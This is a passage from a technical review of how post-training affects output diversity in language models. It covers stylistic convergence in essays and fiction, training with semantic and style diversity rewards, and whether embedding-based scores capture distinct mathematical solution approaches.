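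Increasing the weight of the diversity reward does not change this ratio. If the quality reward is slightly higher for one of the two and the KL penalty is weak, the policy collapses onto that one, as it would without a diversity reward.

The same formula shows that variety in the blind direction survives if the quality reward is equal for the two outputs, because the ratio of their probabilities then stays the same as in the reference model. The example with topics and styles also assumes that the two can vary independently, which they often can't in real text. A model that moves from recipes to eulogies will probably change its tone too, so a reward for new topics would also produce new styles. Which of these effects prevails depends on the quality reward, the encoder and the changes that the policy can easily make, so researchers have to train models on such scores and examine the outputs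 with a held-out measure, meaning an encoder, judge or human rating not used in the training.

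## Can writing style converge while the semantic score stays high?

Reviews of two different restaurants can read as if one person wrote both. A diversity score built on a semantic encoder, which is trained to compare texts by their content, responds mainly to differences in content. Researchers have found sets of model-written texts whose semantic scores match those of human writing but whose style varies far less. It is less clear what happens to style when developers train a model to raise the semantic score.

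### How an encoder learns to ignore content

Semantic encoders are not trained to separate texts by different authors who make the same point. Style encoders are, usually through a form of authorship verification, which means deciding whether the same person wrote two texts. Training pulls texts by one author together and pushes texts by different authors apart.

People return to their favourite subjects, so an encoder trained only on this task could often identify an author by noticing that two posts are both about gardening. Anna Wegmann and co-workers reduced this problem by controlling for the conversation a text came from, because people in the same discussion write about the same subject and differ mainly in how they write. Icard, Zve and colleagues (2025) note in *Embedding Style Beyond Topics* that this control made the embeddings better at representing style independently of content.

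A semantic encoder should place "the soup was COLD!!!" close to "The soup, I regret to say, arrived cold", while a style encoder should place it close to "my bus was late AGAIN!!!" Style here means whatever helps to identify a writer, such as punctuation, capital letters and the use of small grammatical words. It doesn't include the plot of a story or the structure of an argument.

### Essays on the same questions

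Su and colleagues applied a semantic encoder, all-mpnet-base-v2, and the style encoder by Wegmann and co-workers to essays from GEDE, a collection made for research on detecting machine-written text in education. For each of 826 questions, they took one essay by a person and one by a language model.

| Encoder | Measure | Human essays | Model essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Mean pairwise distance | 0.825 | 0.824 |
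| Semantic | Vendi Score | 89.0 | 83.8 |
| Style | Mean pairwise distance | 0.348 | 0.089 |
| Style | Vendi Score | 3.3 | 1.57 |

The numbers are comparable within a row but not between encoders, because each encoder's training gives it its own typical distance between unrelated texts. A style distance of 0.348 and a semantic distance of 0.825 therefore don't show that people vary their subjects more than their style.

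Within the rows, the model essays are 99.9% as far apart as the human essays with the semantic encoder, but 26% as far apart with the style encoder. The Vendi Scores show the same pattern. A Vendi Score can't fall below 1, so the useful measure is how far it exceeds 1. For style, this excess drops from 2.3 to 0.57, or about 75%. Graph Entropy, which performed well in Su and colleagues' benchmark, fell by less than 1% even with the style encoder. This is probably because it depends on how evenly the distances are distributed, not on how large they are, so it barely changes when the distances shrink overall.

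The semantic score stays nearly constant because each set contains one essay per question, so the questions keep the embeddings apart regardless of who writes the answers. A diversity target instead scores several responses to one prompt, where Karouzos and colleagues found that ordinary post-training lowers the semantic score too. The essays show that a semantic score can stay at the human level while style converges, but not that this usually happens with repeated answers to one question.

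### How much style does a semantic encoder register?

A separate style measure would be unnecessary if general-purpose encoders responded strongly to style. Icard and colleagues tested whether they do, using two works of French literature. Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* retells one incident on a bus in many styles, while Félix Fénéon's *Novels in Three Lines* reports all kinds of events in one dry, ironic style. The researchers took 73 texts from each book and had GPT-4o rewrite Queneau's in Fénéon's style and Fénéon's in Queneau's styles. This gave them all four combinations of one or many topics with one or many styles, in both French and English.

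They embedded the texts with 12 encoders, reduced the embeddings to two dimensions, and measured each group's spread as the average distance of its texts from their centre. When the topics varied, varying the style as well increased the spread for all 12 encoders in both languages. When the topic stayed the same, texts in many styles had a wider spread than texts in a single style for eight encoders in French but only five in English, where six encoders showed a statistically significant difference in the opposite direction. Texts on many topics in one style had a wider spread than texts on one topic in many styles for nine encoders in French and 11 in English.

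The comparison with a fixed topic is closer to the conditions of a diversity target, because the responses in a group all answer the same prompt. It suggests that some encoders would reward variety in style and others might slightly penalize it, so a developer can't assume that a semantic target will preserve that variety. However, the test concerns the direction of the effect more than its size. The reduction to two dimensions also distorts distances, so the results can't be converted into a change in mean pairwise distance or the Vendi Score.

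Icard and colleagues estimated how strongly particular features of style correlate with the changes in spread. In the fixed-topic comparison, the strongest correlation was 0.36, for measures of readability and lexical complexity in French; the English figure was 0.18. Function words, such as prepositions and auxiliary verbs, had correlations of −0.28 and −0.25. Even the strongest correlation accounts for only about 13% of the variation. Icard and colleagues suspect that translation weakened some stylistic contrasts in the English texts. Semantic encoders therefore respond to style, but weakly and inconsistently, roughly as in the earlier calculation with topics and styles.

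### Rewriting with the meaning held fixed

An experiment on editing separates style from content more directly, because a rewritten text should keep its subject. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research abstracts that people wrote before ChatGPT's release. GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro polished or rephrased the texts, and the study compared the variance of a writing-complexity score before and after. This score is narrower than a style embedding, but it doesn't depend on a style encoder.

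The variance fell by 21% to 50% in most combinations of model, prompt and dataset in the main results. It fell most when Llama 3 rephrased Reddit stories, from 0.0091 to 0.0045. In one clear exception, the variance among research abstracts rose from 0.0090 to 0.0111 when Llama 3 was instructed to correct syntax and grammar. Gemini's rephrasing of the Reddit stories lowered the variance, but not by a statistically significant amount.

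Across a larger collection of datasets, models and prompts, 87% of the rewritten texts had a cosine similarity above 0.95 to their originals, measured with a general-purpose OpenAI encoder. The set as a whole could still become less spread out. A cosine of 0.95 allows an embedding to turn by 18 degrees, so two texts with a similarity of about 0.8 could in principle both move to the same point. This is unlikely if each rewrite keeps its own plot or research result, because the rewrites would have to move towards each other in meaning.

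The rewriting also weakened clues to the author's personal traits. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to predict these traits from the original texts, then applied the classifiers to the rewritten ones. For age group, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.351 to 0.260, where guessing would have scored 0.244. For gender, it fell from 0.694 to 0.623. The classifiers could still detect some traits, so the models didn't give every text the same voice.

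It is harder to establish whether such editing has made published writing more uniform. Sourati and colleagues also tracked Reddit stories, local news and computer science abstracts over several years, and found that the variance of writing complexity declined in all three after ChatGPT's release. Among the abstracts, the variance was already declining before the release, but it then declined nearly three times as fast.

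Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about a neighbouring field, human-computer interaction, in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*. They analysed the full text of 14,262 papers published between 1982 and 2026 at CHI, a large conference in that field. Reading ease declined, but vocabulary grew more varied and sentence rhythm remained irregular. Papers began to share more phrasing in 2021, before authors could have used ChatGPT, but the amount had returned to its historical level by 2026.

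These results don't directly contradict each other. Abstracts follow tighter conventions than full papers, and vocabulary can grow while the range of complexity narrows. Published papers also mix human and model writing in unknown proportions. Still, the CHI results show that convergence in a model's output doesn't necessarily carry over to a whole community's writing, at least on measures of vocabulary and shared phrasing.

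### When style narrows during post-training

The essay comparison set many human writers against a few models. Style encoders learn to tell authors apart, so this comparison was almost certain to show some loss of style variety. *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) followed one family of models through post-training, so a model can be compared with its own earlier versions.

They used 3,023 short stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 stories that recruited writers wrote in guided workshops, and 100 from StoryStar, a site where anyone can publish. They cut off each story after 40%, 60%, 80% or 90% of its sentences. Four checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model then wrote the rest, with five attempts each. The checkpoints were the base model and the versions after supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization (DPO) and RLVR. The last three were instructed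 to keep the same tone, style and narrative voice.

Li and colleagues encoded every sentence with StyleDistance, another style encoder designed to be independent of content, and averaged the vectors of each continuation. They then calculated the total variance of these averages. If $\bar z$ and $\bar z'$ are the average vectors of two randomly chosen continuations, the variance is

$$V=\operatorname{tr}\operatorname{Cov}(\bar z)=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\bar z-\bar z'\rVert^2$$

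Half the human variance therefore means a typical distance about 71% as large as the human one. They also calculated the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares how similar sentences are within each of two sets with how similar they are across the sets. It measures how far the model's style is from human style and is zero when the two distributions are identical.

The table gives the results for *The New Yorker*. The second and third columns of numbers are relative to human writing, and the last is relative to the base model.

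| Checkpoint | Squared MMD from human style | Variance across stories | Variance, 8 sentences each | Variance among 5 continuations of one opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.25 | 6.03 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| DPO | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| RLVR | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.43 |

The base model's very high variance is partly an artefact of its short continuations, which averaged 12 sentences, compared with 56 for the human endings. Averages over fewer sentences are noisier. When every average was based on eight sentences, the base model's figure dropped from 6.03 to 2.50, but the later checkpoints still varied far less than human writers.

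The prompt also contributed to the decline. The base model had received only the story, without an instruction to continue it. Adding the instruction as plain text lowered the base model's relative variance on a matched set of *New Yorker* stories from 3.02 to 0.70. The RLVR checkpoint reached 0.37 on the same stories, so post-training roughly halved the remaining relative variance. The instruction made little difference on the other two corpora, where relative variance fell with post-training from 0.78 to 0.52 for the workshop stories and from 1.01 to 0.33 for StoryStar.

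The last column is the most informative for diversity targets because it compares several outputs for a single prompt and involves no human writers. The variance among five continuations of the same opening fell by 57% between the base model and the RLVR checkpoint. The largest drop came with DPO, and the checkpoints before and after it received the same kind of prompt and wrote texts of broadly similar length.

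A learned style encoder might misrepresent model-written prose, so Li and colleagues repeated the analysis with surface features such as comma rate, average word length and the proportion of function words. At the last stage, the variance across stories was 0.73 times the human level, and six of the seven features had become more uniform. This supports their conclusion that the direction of the effect doesn't depend on the encoder. It gives weaker support to their claim that the approximate size doesn't either, because a loss of 27% is much smaller than the 48% that StyleDistance showed. The encoder may capture uniformity that these few features miss, or it may exaggerate the collapse in a kind of prose it wasn't trained on.

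The differences between the three kinds of fiction almost disappeared in the RLVR model's continuations. The largest squared MMD between two of the human corpora was 0.61, while the largest between two sets of continuations was 0.01. A diversity target computed separately for each prompt would miss this loss even if it used a style encoder.

Li and colleagues also used a semantic encoder, text-embedding-3-large, to measure how far a story moves from one sentence to the next. The average step was slightly larger for the RLVR checkpoint than for people (1.167 compared with 1.133), but the standard deviation of the steps was smaller (0.095 compared with 0.117). People alternated more between staying with a subject and suddenly leaving it, whereas the model's stories changed subject at a steadier pace. Averaging these distances would therefore make the model's stories look slightly more varied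 than the human ones. The distances measure movement within a story, not differences between stories, but they show how a semantic average can remain high while the pattern behind it becomes more regular.

It is unclear how far the style results extend to other models. The instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 also varied less in thematic movement than the base versions, but their style narrowed less consistently.

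### Repeated plots

Stories can also converge in content. Li and colleagues cite three studies of this. Xu and colleagues found that different post-trained models independently reuse the same narrative moves. Russell and colleagues found that model-written stories favour tidy plots with a single thread and occupy a narrower range of narrative forms than human stories. Hamilton and Mimno traced recurring names, settings and professions to preference data rather than pretraining text.

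A semantic encoder should detect some of this repetition, such as two stories about the same lighthouse keeper. It is less likely to detect a plot repeated with new characters, because sentence encoders respond so strongly to a shared subject.

A semantic score may also miss changes in a story's emotional intensity. Li and colleagues used a classifier to label the main emotion of each sentence in the *New Yorker* continuations. Sentences expressing conflict, such as anger or disapproval, made up 20% of the human writers' sentences but 8% of the RLVR checkpoint's. The share expressing surprise or curiosity was also lower, at 13% compared with 21%, while the share of neutral sentences was higher, at 45% compared with 29%. The classifier agreed only moderately well with its test labels, but Li and colleagues calculated that its errors would make the difference look smaller than it is.

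### Training on semantic and stylistic difference

The measurements so far come from models not trained on a diversity score. Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (*Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, 2025) trained models with separate diversity targets for content and style. Their data came from a Reddit forum where one user posts a story idea and others reply with stories. Each prompt therefore had several human responses, with upvotes as a rough measure of quality.

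They started from DPO and a related method called ORPO, both of which increase the probability of a preferred response relative to a rejected one. Chung and colleagues multiplied the loss for each pair by the deviation of the preferred response, which is its average embedding distance from the other responses to the same prompt:

$$\mathcal L=-\,\mathbb E\bigl[\delta_w\,\log\sigma(\beta\,m)\bigr]$$

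Here $\delta_w$ is the deviation, $m$ measures how much more the model favours the preferred response over the rejected one than it did after supervised fine-tuning, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a constant. They rescaled the deviations to give the most typical response to each prompt a weight of zero, so the model learned mostly from good stories that differed from the rest.

One version measured deviation with a semantic encoder, a second used the style encoder from Wegmann and co-workers, and a third combined the two. The researchers trained all three on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, then scored four stories for each of 1,000 prompts. The semantic version raised semantic diversity, the style version raised stylistic diversity, and the combined version raised both. The combined Llama model came close to the human stories in semantic diversity and was slightly below them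 in stylistic diversity. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other existing assistants scored low on both.

Chung and colleagues draw conclusions only about the kind of diversity each version targeted, so they don't conclude whether the semantic version made style more uniform or preserved it. They combined two signals, which suggests that they didn't expect one kind of diversity to follow automatically from the other.

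Style is also less likely to collapse with this training method than with reinforcement learning. The model learned from a fixed set of stories by many people, so a story with an unusual subject usually came with its own author's style. The model couldn't get a higher weight by generating outputs that exploit the encoder, as a model in reinforcement learning can.

The evaluation is only a partial check, because Chung and colleagues used the same two encoders for training and testing. As a held-out measure, five of the authors compared sets of four stories without knowing which model had written them. They judged the combined Llama version more diverse than ordinary DPO in 62% of comparisons and less diverse in 26%. Their agreement on this question was very low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judges also read summaries, which remove the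 original style, because comparing eight long stories at once could have overloaded them. The human ratings therefore support the gain in content diversity, but the evidence for the gain in style diversity still comes only from the encoder used in training.

*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* offers more direct evidence that other properties can collapse during diversity-preserving training. It finds that stories' emotional arcs and types of opening still became less varied in models trained with methods meant to preserve diversity. Researchers usually judge such methods by lexical and embedding scores. However, these properties are closer to narrative structure than to style, and the methods may not have used a semantic score as their target.

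Its preliminary explanation is that training exploits and amplifies preferences hidden in the reward. This fits the earlier formula, under which a slight preference in the quality reward determines which outputs the model keeps producing when they all earn the same diversity credit.

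## Can a model narrow its reasoning strategies while its solutions still look varied?

A mathematics problem often has several good solutions. Suppose a child has two red, three blue and four green cubes and builds towers eight cubes high. One solution counts the possible towers by the colour of the leftover cube, which gives three cases and 280 + 420 + 560 = 1,260 towers. Another puts the leftover cube on top, which turns each tower into a different arrangement of all nine cubes, and there are $9!/(2!\,3!\,4!) = 1{,}260$ of those. A model that writes out the three cases in ten different wordings has produced ten solutions that all use the same idea.

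The cube problem is one of 80 competition problems for which *Beyond Accuracy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 217 solution strategies from an online community of human solvers. Four models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 95% to 100% of the problems when asked for a single solution. When asked for several distinct strategies per problem, they each produced between 110 and 184 valid ones, including some that weren't in the catalogue. The comparison favours the humans, because the catalogue pools many contributors and each model answered only once. But even after three runs on a subset of 20 problems, the strongest model had found only 39 of the 55 human strategies.

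A model can therefore be highly accurate while using a limited range of strategies. An embedding diversity score is useful here only if it depends more on the strategy than on how the solution is written.

### What counts as a different approach

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, studied this question most directly. They define approach-level diversity as variation in the strategies behind correct solutions to the same problem. Two solutions follow different approaches if they differ meaningfully in at least one of these respects:

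- the mathematical tools, such as algebra or geometry
- the way the solution sets up the problem, such as defining an auxiliary function or substituting directly
- the viewpoint, such as coordinate geometry or classical geometry without coordinates

Differences in wording, notation, layout or level of detail don't count.

To test whether people can apply this definition, the researchers selected 20 problems from MATH, a standard collection of competition problems, and four pairs of correct model-written solutions for each. Seventeen annotators with engineering-related degrees labelled the 80 pairs. Two annotators labelled each pair, and they agreed on 80% of them. Because the researchers had chosen equal numbers of same-approach and different-approach pairs, two people guessing at random would have agreed on about half. Agreement reached 91% in algebra but only 67% in geometry and in counting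 and probability, so the boundary between approaches is much clearer in some fields than in others. In the cube problem, for example, one model counted all possible colourings and subtracted the invalid ones. Yang and colleagues grouped this with the count by cases, but another coder might have called it a third strategy.

### Why the embedding of a whole solution misses the approach

Lee and colleagues compared the human labels with two common distances between solutions. One was cosine distance between embeddings, and the other was bigram distance, which is larger when two texts share fewer adjacent word pairs. Both distances sometimes overstated and sometimes understated how different two solutions were. In one example, two solutions used the discriminant of a quadratic but differed in their algebra, while a third used another method with notation much like the second's. Both distances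 rated the second solution as closer to the third than to the first.

One cause is what the researchers call shared scaffolding. Most correct solutions restate the conditions, go through common setup steps and format the answer in the same way, whatever their approach. For each word in a solution, the researchers calculated the share of correct solutions that also contained it. They averaged these shares for each problem, and the median across problems was 61%. Both distances separated the approaches much less well on problems above the median than on problems below it.

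The other cause is paraphrasing that keeps the same approach. The researchers had solutions rewritten with small changes in wording or notation, such as $mx - y + b = 0$ instead of $y = mx + b$. These changes alone pushed pairs with the same approach further apart than pairs with different approaches. Changing the whole presentation as well, for example from detailed to compact, added little.

A simplified calculation with invented weights shows how the two causes combine. Suppose the scaffolding contributes 0.6 to the similarity of two solutions, identical wording contributes 0.3 and an identical approach contributes 0.1. Two solutions that use the same approach but different wording have a similarity of 0.7, and two that use different approaches but the same wording have a similarity of 0.9. A reward based on distance would then be three times as large for new wording as for a new approach.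 The human labels show that real distances can produce the same reversal.

Physics exams offer some indirect support. Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer (2026) embedded 992 student solutions from a thermodynamics exam for *Testing the Validity of Embedding-Based Similarity and Clustering for Handwritten Physics Solutions*, using five kinds of transcription and nine embedding methods. Embedding similarity predicted grade similarity only modestly throughout, but grades are a poor proxy for strategy because two different valid methods can both earn full marks. More relevant experiments with synthetic data suggested that embeddings group physics solutions mainly by surface features, as novices do.

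### Telling two approaches from three

Human labels for 80 pairs are too few to evaluate whole sets of solutions, so Lee and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as a judge to group the correct solutions to a problem by approach. The judge matched the human reference labels on 85% of the pairs, including 62 of the 64 where both annotators had agreed. That leaves only about 6 matches among the 16 disputed pairs, which the researchers had settled themselves, so the judge is reliable on clear cases but not on borderline ones.

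The researchers also needed problems that can be solved in several ways. GPT-5.2 proposed four plans for each problem, the smaller model Qwen3-4B tried to carry them out, and the researchers kept problems where at least three distinct plans led to a correct answer. About 33% of the MATH training problems passed, compared with 49% of the harder OlympiadBench and 0.7% of GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Diverse approaches are therefore a more meaningful goal on hard problems than on easy ones.

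The researchers used 469 of these problems to test whether diversity scores rank the more varied of two sets higher. Each set contained four correct solutions, and one set covered exactly one more approach than the other. All the scores did reasonably well at comparing one approach with two, but much worse at two against three and three against four. The pattern held for cosine distance with several other encoders, including two designed for code, and on problems from OlympiadBench.

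Part of the decline is a matter of arithmetic, because most of these scores average over pairs.

| Approaches in the set of four | Division of the solutions | Pairs with different approaches, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 + 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 + 1 + 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 | 6 |

Going from one approach to two changes four pairs, but each further approach changes only one. A distance that depended only on the approach would still rank every comparison correctly. But real distances also vary with the wording, which can easily hide a difference of one pair.

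Averaging is only part of the explanation. When the researchers compared individual pairs, cosine distance was the weakest of the three measures tested, whichever of the three models had written the solutions. Bigram distance was the best for two of the models, even though it uses no encoder.

### Comparing steps or answers instead

If whole solutions contain too much shared text, a natural remedy is to remove it before computing the embedding. Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Path Divergence*, have a language model reduce each solution to a list of three to five steps, with specific numbers left out. An encoder embeds every step. For each of the $m$ steps $a_i$ in the shorter list, the program finds the closest step $b_j$ in the longer one, then averages the distances:

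$$\text{RPD}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\min_j\bigl(1-\cos(e_{a_i},e_{b_j})\bigr)$$

A solution that only restates another in more detail gets a low score, because each step of the shorter version has a close match in the longer one. The order of the steps does not affect the score.

Ju and colleagues tested RPD on 100 problems with many solutions each. Each method picked the two solutions it rated as most different, and a language model judged whether they used different strategies. Random choice succeeded for 27% of the problems, embeddings of the full text for 40%, embeddings of the summaries for 48%, and RPD for 53%. These percentages are more useful for ranking the methods than as absolute success rates. In an earlier check of the 1,600 problems from which the 100 came, 58% were judged to have solutions that all used essentially one strategy. By that standard, no method could have succeeded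 on much more than 42%, so the two checks probably used different criteria for what counts as a different strategy.

Later results are less favourable. Lee and colleagues found that RPD was no better than bigram distance at separating pairs of solutions that used different approaches from pairs that used the same one. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Reasoning Paths Matter*, found a case where RPD was plainly misleading. One of their small models had an RPD of 0.50 on logic problems under one training method, while its next highest score under any other method was 0.17. With the first method, its outputs alternated between short direct answers and long restatements of the premises, and summarizing the steps had not removed the effect of this unstable style on the score.

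Liu and colleagues also define a different path more broadly. Their method creates new training solutions by applying rules such as rewriting $a(b+c)$ as $ab+ac$, a change that Lee and colleagues' judge would be told to ignore. Such variation may still be useful. Models with a higher RPD after supervised fine-tuning tended to be more accurate after reinforcement learning, with an average rank correlation of 0.77. The evidence is limited because each ranking contained only four training methods, but it suggests that a score can help training without measuring approaches in the strict sense.

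Another option is to look only at the answer. Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Probing-Guided Search for Diverse Solution Exploration of LLMs*, studied the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with arithmetic operations to reach 24. They sampled 512 responses from Qwen3-8B for each of 204 puzzles and grouped the solutions by their underlying logic, so $7\times5-10-1$ and $7\times5-(10+1)$ belong to the same group. They then calculated how often two responses from the same group were more similar than two responses from different groups. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

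| Part of the response | Sentence encoder | Hidden states of Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Final answer only | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Hidden states, the vectors a language model computes internally for each token, did no better here than the ordinary sentence encoder, so the improvement came from isolating the answer. Whole responses had an average cosine similarity of 0.95, which left little room for differences between the solutions.

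The Game of 24 is an unusually easy case for this remedy because the final answer is an expression that shows the method. By contrast, the two ways of counting cube towers both end in 1,260, so a sentence encoder given only that number could not tell them apart. Hidden states might retain some trace of the preceding reasoning, but the Game of 24 experiment doesn't establish that they do when different methods give the same final answer.

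Fang and colleagues used the hidden states to guide a search during generation, without training the model. At each step, they prompted the model for its likely answer and kept partial solutions that led to different answers. With this search, sixteen responses covered 69% of the known solution groups, compared with 62% for ordinary sampling at temperature 1, while accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

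### What happened to approaches during training

Lee and colleagues also studied the effect of diversity rewards in training. They trained Qwen2.5 base models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on MATH for 100 steps, using four methods. Plain GRPO rewarded only correct answers. DQO, the method by Chen and colleagues, added a reward for the volume spanned by the embeddings, and was the only one of the four to use an embedding diversity score as a training target. Two versions of a method called DIVER added rewards for correct solutions that differed from the others in the group. DIVER-TD rewarded textual difference, and DIVER-ED rewarded equations that no other solution contained.

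The outcome measure was approach coverage, the expected number of distinct approaches in 16 correct solutions to a problem. If a model produces $M$ correct solutions and $n_i$ of them use approach $i$, the estimate is

$$\text{coverage}=\sum_i\left(1-\binom{M-n_i}{16}\Big/\binom{M}{16}\right)$$

Each term is the probability that approach $i$ appears at least once among 16 solutions drawn from the $M$. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly 64 times, using one approach 60 times, another three times and a third once. The terms are 1.00, 0.58 and 0.25, so its coverage is 1.83. If it used the three approaches about equally often, its coverage would be almost 3. Coverage therefore falls when a model rarely uses an approach, even if the model can still produce it.

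The table shows coverage on 150 problems that allow several approaches, and single-attempt accuracy on OlympiadBench. The three-seed column gives the mean and standard deviation over three training runs with different random seeds.

| Model | 3B coverage | 3B coverage, three seeds | 3B accuracy | 7B coverage | 7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2.302 | – | 15.2% | 1.956 | 19.1% |
| GRPO | 1.786 | 1.707 ± 0.091 | 27.8% | 1.761 | 37.1% |
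| DQO | 1.853 | 1.690 ± 0.141 | 26.5% | 1.508 | 31.9% |
| DIVER-TD | 1.519 | 1.613 ± 0.088 | 28.2% | 1.524 | 38.4% |
| DIVER-ED | 1.884 | 1.753 ± 0.124 | 29.3% | 1.573 | 39.4% |

Every method reduced coverage at both model sizes. For the 3B model, the loss is four to seven times the standard deviation between seeds, and it also appears when Claude Sonnet 5 replaces GPT-5.2 as the judge. None of these diversity rewards preserved the base model's range of approaches.

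It is harder to tell whether the embedding reward did better or worse than no diversity reward. In the main 3B run, DQO ended slightly above GRPO. Over three seeds it averaged 0.017 below, a negligible difference next to the variation between runs. The second judge also scored DQO lower than GRPO in the main run, at 1.766 compared with 1.791. When training continued to 200 steps, DQO retained more coverage than GRPO, at 1.587 compared with 1.450, but only GRPO gained accuracy from the additional steps. Some of DQO's advantage in coverage may reflect that it had learned less.

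At 7B, DQO lost more than twice as much coverage as GRPO and was also five points less accurate. This is the strongest sign that an embedding target can worsen results, but it comes from one run per method. If the 7B runs vary as much as the 3B runs, the 0.25 gap in coverage loss is about 1.5 times the standard deviation of such a difference, so it could be due to chance.

Lee and colleagues also don't report DQO's embedding score during training, so their conclusion that the target stays high while approaches disappear is based on DIVER. The DQO results show that rewarding embedding diversity failed to preserve the approaches, but not whether the policy earned the reward through superficial changes or the reward was too weak to change its outputs much.

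### What DIVER's rising scores consisted of

For DIVER, Lee and colleagues could follow the target and the approaches together. Both versions maintained the kind of diversity they rewarded, and the scores rose between steps 25 and 100, yet both models ended with fewer approaches than the base model. To find out where the textual gain came from, the researchers separated pairs of solutions with the same approach from pairs with different approaches. If $\alpha$ is the share of same-approach pairs, and $\mu_s$ and $\mu_d$ are the average textual distances within the two groups, then

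$$\text{TD}=\alpha\,\mu_s+(1-\alpha)\,\mu_d$$

The change between two checkpoints has three parts:

$$\Delta\text{TD}=\bar\alpha\,\Delta\mu_s+(1-\bar\alpha)\,\Delta\mu_d+\Delta\alpha\,(\bar\mu_s-\bar\mu_d)$$

where a bar denotes the average over the two checkpoints. The first part is the gain from greater differences among solutions with the same approach, and it made up 80.6% of the total. The rest came from greater differences between approaches and from changes in how many pairs shared an approach.

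The 80.6% confirms that the score rose mostly through variation within approaches, but it doesn't show that training increased this variation more than the variation between approaches. When a model uses few approaches, most pairs of solutions share an approach, as 88% do in the earlier example with 60, 3 and 1 solutions. If all the distances in that set grew by the same amount, the formula would still attribute 88% of the gain to same-approach pairs.

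The equation analysis is more informative on that point because it compares sets with a fixed mix of approaches. Between the two checkpoints, equation diversity stayed relatively stable in sets with two solutions from each of two approaches. It rose sharply in sets of four solutions that shared one approach, because the policy had come to write the algebra of a single method in more ways.

DIVER's targets are textual and symbolic, so these results don't prove that an embedding target would behave the same way. They do make it plausible, because embeddings are also sensitive to paraphrase, and cosine distance was even worse than bigram distance at separating approaches. Using a language model's count of approaches as the target didn't solve the problem either, because coverage, as measured by an independent judge, fell below that of plain GRPO.

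A second method with a fixed encoder illustrates how far the two notions of strategy can differ. In *SD-E²*, Mishra, Lukas and Lahlou (2026) trained small models to write several strategies within one response. If no strategy reached the right answer, the reward was the number of distinct strategies multiplied by their average embedding distance, up to a limit. A strategy counted as distinct if its cosine similarity to those already counted was below a threshold. On GSM8K, the trained model averaged 9.8 "semantically distinct" strategies per question.

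Lee and colleagues' filter, by contrast, found only 9 of 1,319 GSM8K test problems with at least three workable approaches. The filter also rejects problems with very short solutions and considers at most four plans, so some of the other problems may have more than one approach. Still, a school word problem seldom has ten solutions that differ in more than wording or the order of calculations. At its threshold, the encoder probably counted many such variants as separate strategies.

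The training did improve accuracy. Mishra and colleagues report 82.0% for their method and 76.8% for a version of GRPO that rewarded only outcomes. But a version that encouraged exploration without using embeddings reached 80.5%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the encoder.

### Reinforcement learning can also bring up new approaches

A model can adopt new strategies even as the average number it uses per question falls. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the base version of Qwen3-14B with a version trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. They sampled 16 responses from each version to 240 questions in mathematics, science and programming. A language model described the strategy, or "route", of each response, then grouped the descriptions with no label showing which version they came from. The average number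 of routes per question fell from 3.24 in the base version to 2.66 in the trained one.

At the same time, 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a route that appeared in none of the base model's 16 responses to the same question. One programming task asked for the positions where one pattern occurs close to another. All 16 base responses compared the positions pair by pair, while 11 of the trained model's 16 used binary search. On another task, the range of routes narrowed. The base model used three routes, and the trained model used only binary search, which eight of the base responses had already used.

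The base model may already have been able to produce the new routes. If it uses a route in 5% of its responses, a sample of 16 responses has a 44% chance of missing it. Reinforcement learning could then make the route common without having created it. Cheng and colleagues analyse an idealized model in which training shifts probability among strategies that the base model already has. Some rare strategies become more likely, while others nearly vanish.

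The counts are also not directly comparable to approach coverage, because a route counted even if it didn't lead to a correct answer. Part of the decline may come from the model abandoning bad methods. This objection doesn't apply to Lee and colleagues' results, because coverage counts only correct solutions.

The loss also depends on the training method. *DyJR* (2026) presents a replay-based method for preserving diversity in RLVR and compares 16 complete responses to each of 50 problems. A language-model judge found more distinct strategies after this training than after GRPO. This suggests that training on verifiable rewards doesn't have to narrow strategies as much as GRPO does. However, the test was small and counted incorrect attempts too, and it doesn't show that the method preserved all of the base model's alternatives.

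### When variety in approach is useful

A model that solves every problem correctly in one way may be all that a user needs. Variety becomes more valuable when a system generates several solutions and chooses among them, a practice called test-time scaling. The simplest version is a majority vote on the final answer. To separate the effect of different approaches from that of more attempts, Lee and colleagues gave three small models written plans for different approaches and collected solutions that followed each plan. They formed sets of equal size that covered one, two or four approaches, with the same average solution quality in every set. The table gives the accuracy of a majority vote over 16 solutions.

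| Model | One approach | Two approaches | Four approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.1% | 62.9% | 64.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.0% | 51.4% | 57.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 65.2% | 69.6% | 71.6% |

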